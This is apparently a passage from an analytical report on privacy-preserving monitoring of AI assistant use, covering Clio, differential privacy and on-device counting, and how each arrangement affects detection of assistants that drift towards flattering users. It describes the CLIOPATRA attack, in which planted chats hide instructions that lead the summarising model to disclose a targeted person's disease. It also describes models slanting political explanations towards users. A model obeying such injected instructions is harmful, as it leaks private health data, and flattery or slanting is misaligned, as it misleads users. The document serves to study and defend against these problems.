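1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
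2. Clio groups similar answers and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model describes each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A final model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Clio recovered the true mix of topics in 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Anthropic also used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating spam. Each conversation could look harmless, so the abuse was easier to see in aggregate. Detecting harm therefore doesn't always require examining individuals, although banning the accounts required a way to trace the pattern to the people behind it.

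Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an outsider could use its summaries to learn a particular person's disease. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and writes a chat containing those details so that Clio will group it with the person's own chat. The attacker's chat also contains hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal the disease. If Clio discards groups smaller than 50, the attacker submits 49 copies, so that Clio keeps the group only if the person's chat joins it.

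The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations plus invented medical chats. The attacker could confidently name the disease for 17% of the targets when Clio used Claude models, and for up to 65% with other models. At least 98% of those answers were correct. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the figure for Claude fell to 2%, but all of those answers were correct. In a related test, Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 summaries that exposed a disease.

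Anthropic, which has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, considers the attack possible but impractical. It argues that an attacker wouldn't know a study's question or dates in advance, and that the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system to study about 250,000 conversations each. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy experts at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They worked from finished summaries, so they didn't test an attack using planted chats.

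Sampling is a substantial obstacle for an attacker. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still have only a 0.1% chance of being included. But this protection depends on the attacker's resources and on how the provider runs each study.

Differential privacy puts a firmer limit on what such summaries can reveal. *Differentially Private Insights into AI Use* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Urania, a system similar to Clio. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. An ε of 25 gives almost no worst-case guarantee, but even that little noise helped in practice. However, Urania's summaries cover the topics less well.

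Summaries can also mislead. Anthropic found that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when nothing went wrong. Such errors are hard to catch because, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) points out, nobody can read the underlying conversations. A survey of flattery would therefore need to allow the answer "nothing notable".

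### Counting without reading

Clio works on conversations that the provider already holds. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system for data that starts on people's phones. The phone encrypts each record and specifies which programs may process it. Protected server hardware releases the decryption key only to those programs. A language model running inside the hardware answers a question about each record, and a counting program totals the answers and releases only those totals, with noise added.

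Google uses the system in its Recorder app, for people who have agreed to help improve it. A language model sorts transcripts of their recordings into topics, and the published example has a user-level epsilon of 1. Google can freely change what it asks the model, because the privacy guarantee comes from the counting step. The system can also have a model rate the summaries that the phone wrote, which would let a provider test how on-device models behave in real use without seeing anyone's recordings. But the recordings do leave the phone, in encrypted form, and Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current protected hardware has known weaknesses.

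A phone could check its own user vector and send only a yes or no to whether the vector has drifted towards flattery. If each person can change the total number of yes answers by at most one, a standard way to achieve ε = 1 is to add Laplace noise of scale 1 to the total. This noise falls between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time, so if 40 phones report drift, the provider will usually see a total between 37 and 43 and can easily tell that many vectors have drifted.

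The noise hides a single case. If one phone reports drift, the noisy total has a 50% chance of being at least 1. If none does, the chance is about 18%. A total of at least 1 therefore multiplies the odds that a phone reported drift by 2.7, the most that ε = 1 allows, and doesn't show which phone it was.

Systems of this kind often withhold small totals. In an example from Tandon (2026), the Google system releases the counts for reminders and business meetings but not for an encounter with aliens. With a threshold of 12, a group of 40 would almost certainly appear in the results, while a single case would appear about once in 120,000 attempts.

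The check's mistakes may hide more than the noise does. If a million phones run a check with a 1% false-alarm rate, about 10,000 will report drift by mistake, and chance alone can move that number by 200 in either direction, enough to hide 40 real cases. Frequent reporting also increases the noise. If the provider publishes a total every week for a year within an overall privacy budget of 1, it can use only about 0.02 each week, and the noise then ranges from about −156 to 156. The provider can therefore see a pattern in dozens of people only if the check is very accurate and it doesn't publish totals too often.

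### One drifting vector under each safeguard

With central storage, the provider has all four abilities. Its staff can search for vectors that weight praise above candour, read the conversations behind them, and reset one person's vector.

Central DP doesn't affect this oversight, because the provider still holds the original choices, but local DP does. Suppose someone makes 20 comparisons and prefers the flattering answer 80% of the time. With ε = 1 for each choice, about 13 of the 20 reports would favour flattery. Someone with no preference would produce that many or more 13% of the time, so the provider couldn't be sure that this person's vector had drifted. It could still clearly detect the same shift in an average over 1,000 people.

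Under joint DP, a provider that stores the vectors can notice and correct the drift as easily as with central storage. If each phone keeps its own vector and sends nothing back, the provider has only the shared features, which one person's choices barely affect.

In federated training with secure aggregation, the provider can test the shared model for flattery after each round. It would notice a shift if many phones pushed the model in the same direction, but one phone among 1,000 moves the average update by only a thousandth of its own update. A large group can also go unnoticed if an equally large group pushes the other way.

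With on-device adaptation, the provider receives no information about the drift. It can still intervene for all users at once by sending a software update with tighter limits, or by replacing the shared features so that phones have to fit new vectors.

The user, or someone who reads the answers, might notice the flattery under any arrangement. The table shows who else could.

| Arrangement | One person's drift | Drift in dozens of people | Who could correct it |
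|---|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Provider | Provider | Provider, for one person or everyone |
| Central DP | Provider, from the stored choices | Provider | Provider, for one person or everyone |
| Local DP | Provider, with little confidence | Provider, from averages | Provider, mainly for everyone |
| Joint DP, vectors on the server | Provider | Provider | Provider, for one person or everyone |
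| Joint DP, vectors on phones | The phone, if it runs a check | Provider, if phones send private counts | The phone for one person; the provider for everyone |
| Federated training with secure aggregation | The phone, if it runs a check | Provider, if the shared model shifts or phones send private counts | The phone for one person; the provider for everyone |
| On-device adaptation | The phone, if it runs a check | Provider, if phones send private counts | The phone for one person; the provider for everyone |

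Sending private counts is an exception to strict on-device adaptation, because some information leaves the phone. Without these counts, the provider depends on complaints and on tests with its own staff or volunteers.

Privacy mainly reduces the provider's oversight of rare problems that nobody expected. Limits and checks cover the problems that designers foresaw, and counts reveal the common ones. To detect a harm that is neither foreseen nor common, the provider may need to read an individual's data.

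### When the overseer is the danger

If a user's vector reveals their religion or politics, the provider's access to it may be a greater danger to them than flattery. A search that finds users with a high weight on praise can just as easily find those with a high weight on religious framing. An insider could run that search, or a government could order the provider to run it.

Knowledge of a person's values also makes some of the harms possible. Jain and colleagues found that models slanted political explanations towards a user's views only when they could infer those views from earlier conversations. The slant was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. A provider that collects data on people's values to watch for manipulation therefore also has the information it would need to manipulate them.

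Correcting a vector means overruling the user's choices, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a taste for praise needs correcting. *Personalisation within bounds* criticises technology providers for prescribing definitions of inherently subjective values. If staff can adjust individual vectors, the provider regains a power that personalisation was meant to give to users.

Access also doesn't ensure that the provider will act. ChatGPT is a cloud service, so the company's servers had processed every message from the user who came to believe he was a superhero. Providers also have a commercial reason not to curb flattery, because users tend to reward it.

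A person could instead choose to share their vector and some conversations with the provider or an independent auditor when something seems wrong. This would allow close examination without routine access, but it relies on the person noticing a problem, and someone whose assistant constantly agrees with them may be especially unlikely to notice. Limits set in advance don't rely on the person noticing. Somebody still has to decide how much praise is too much, but the provider can publish the limits for others to challenge, whereas people can't see when the provider searches their stored vectors.
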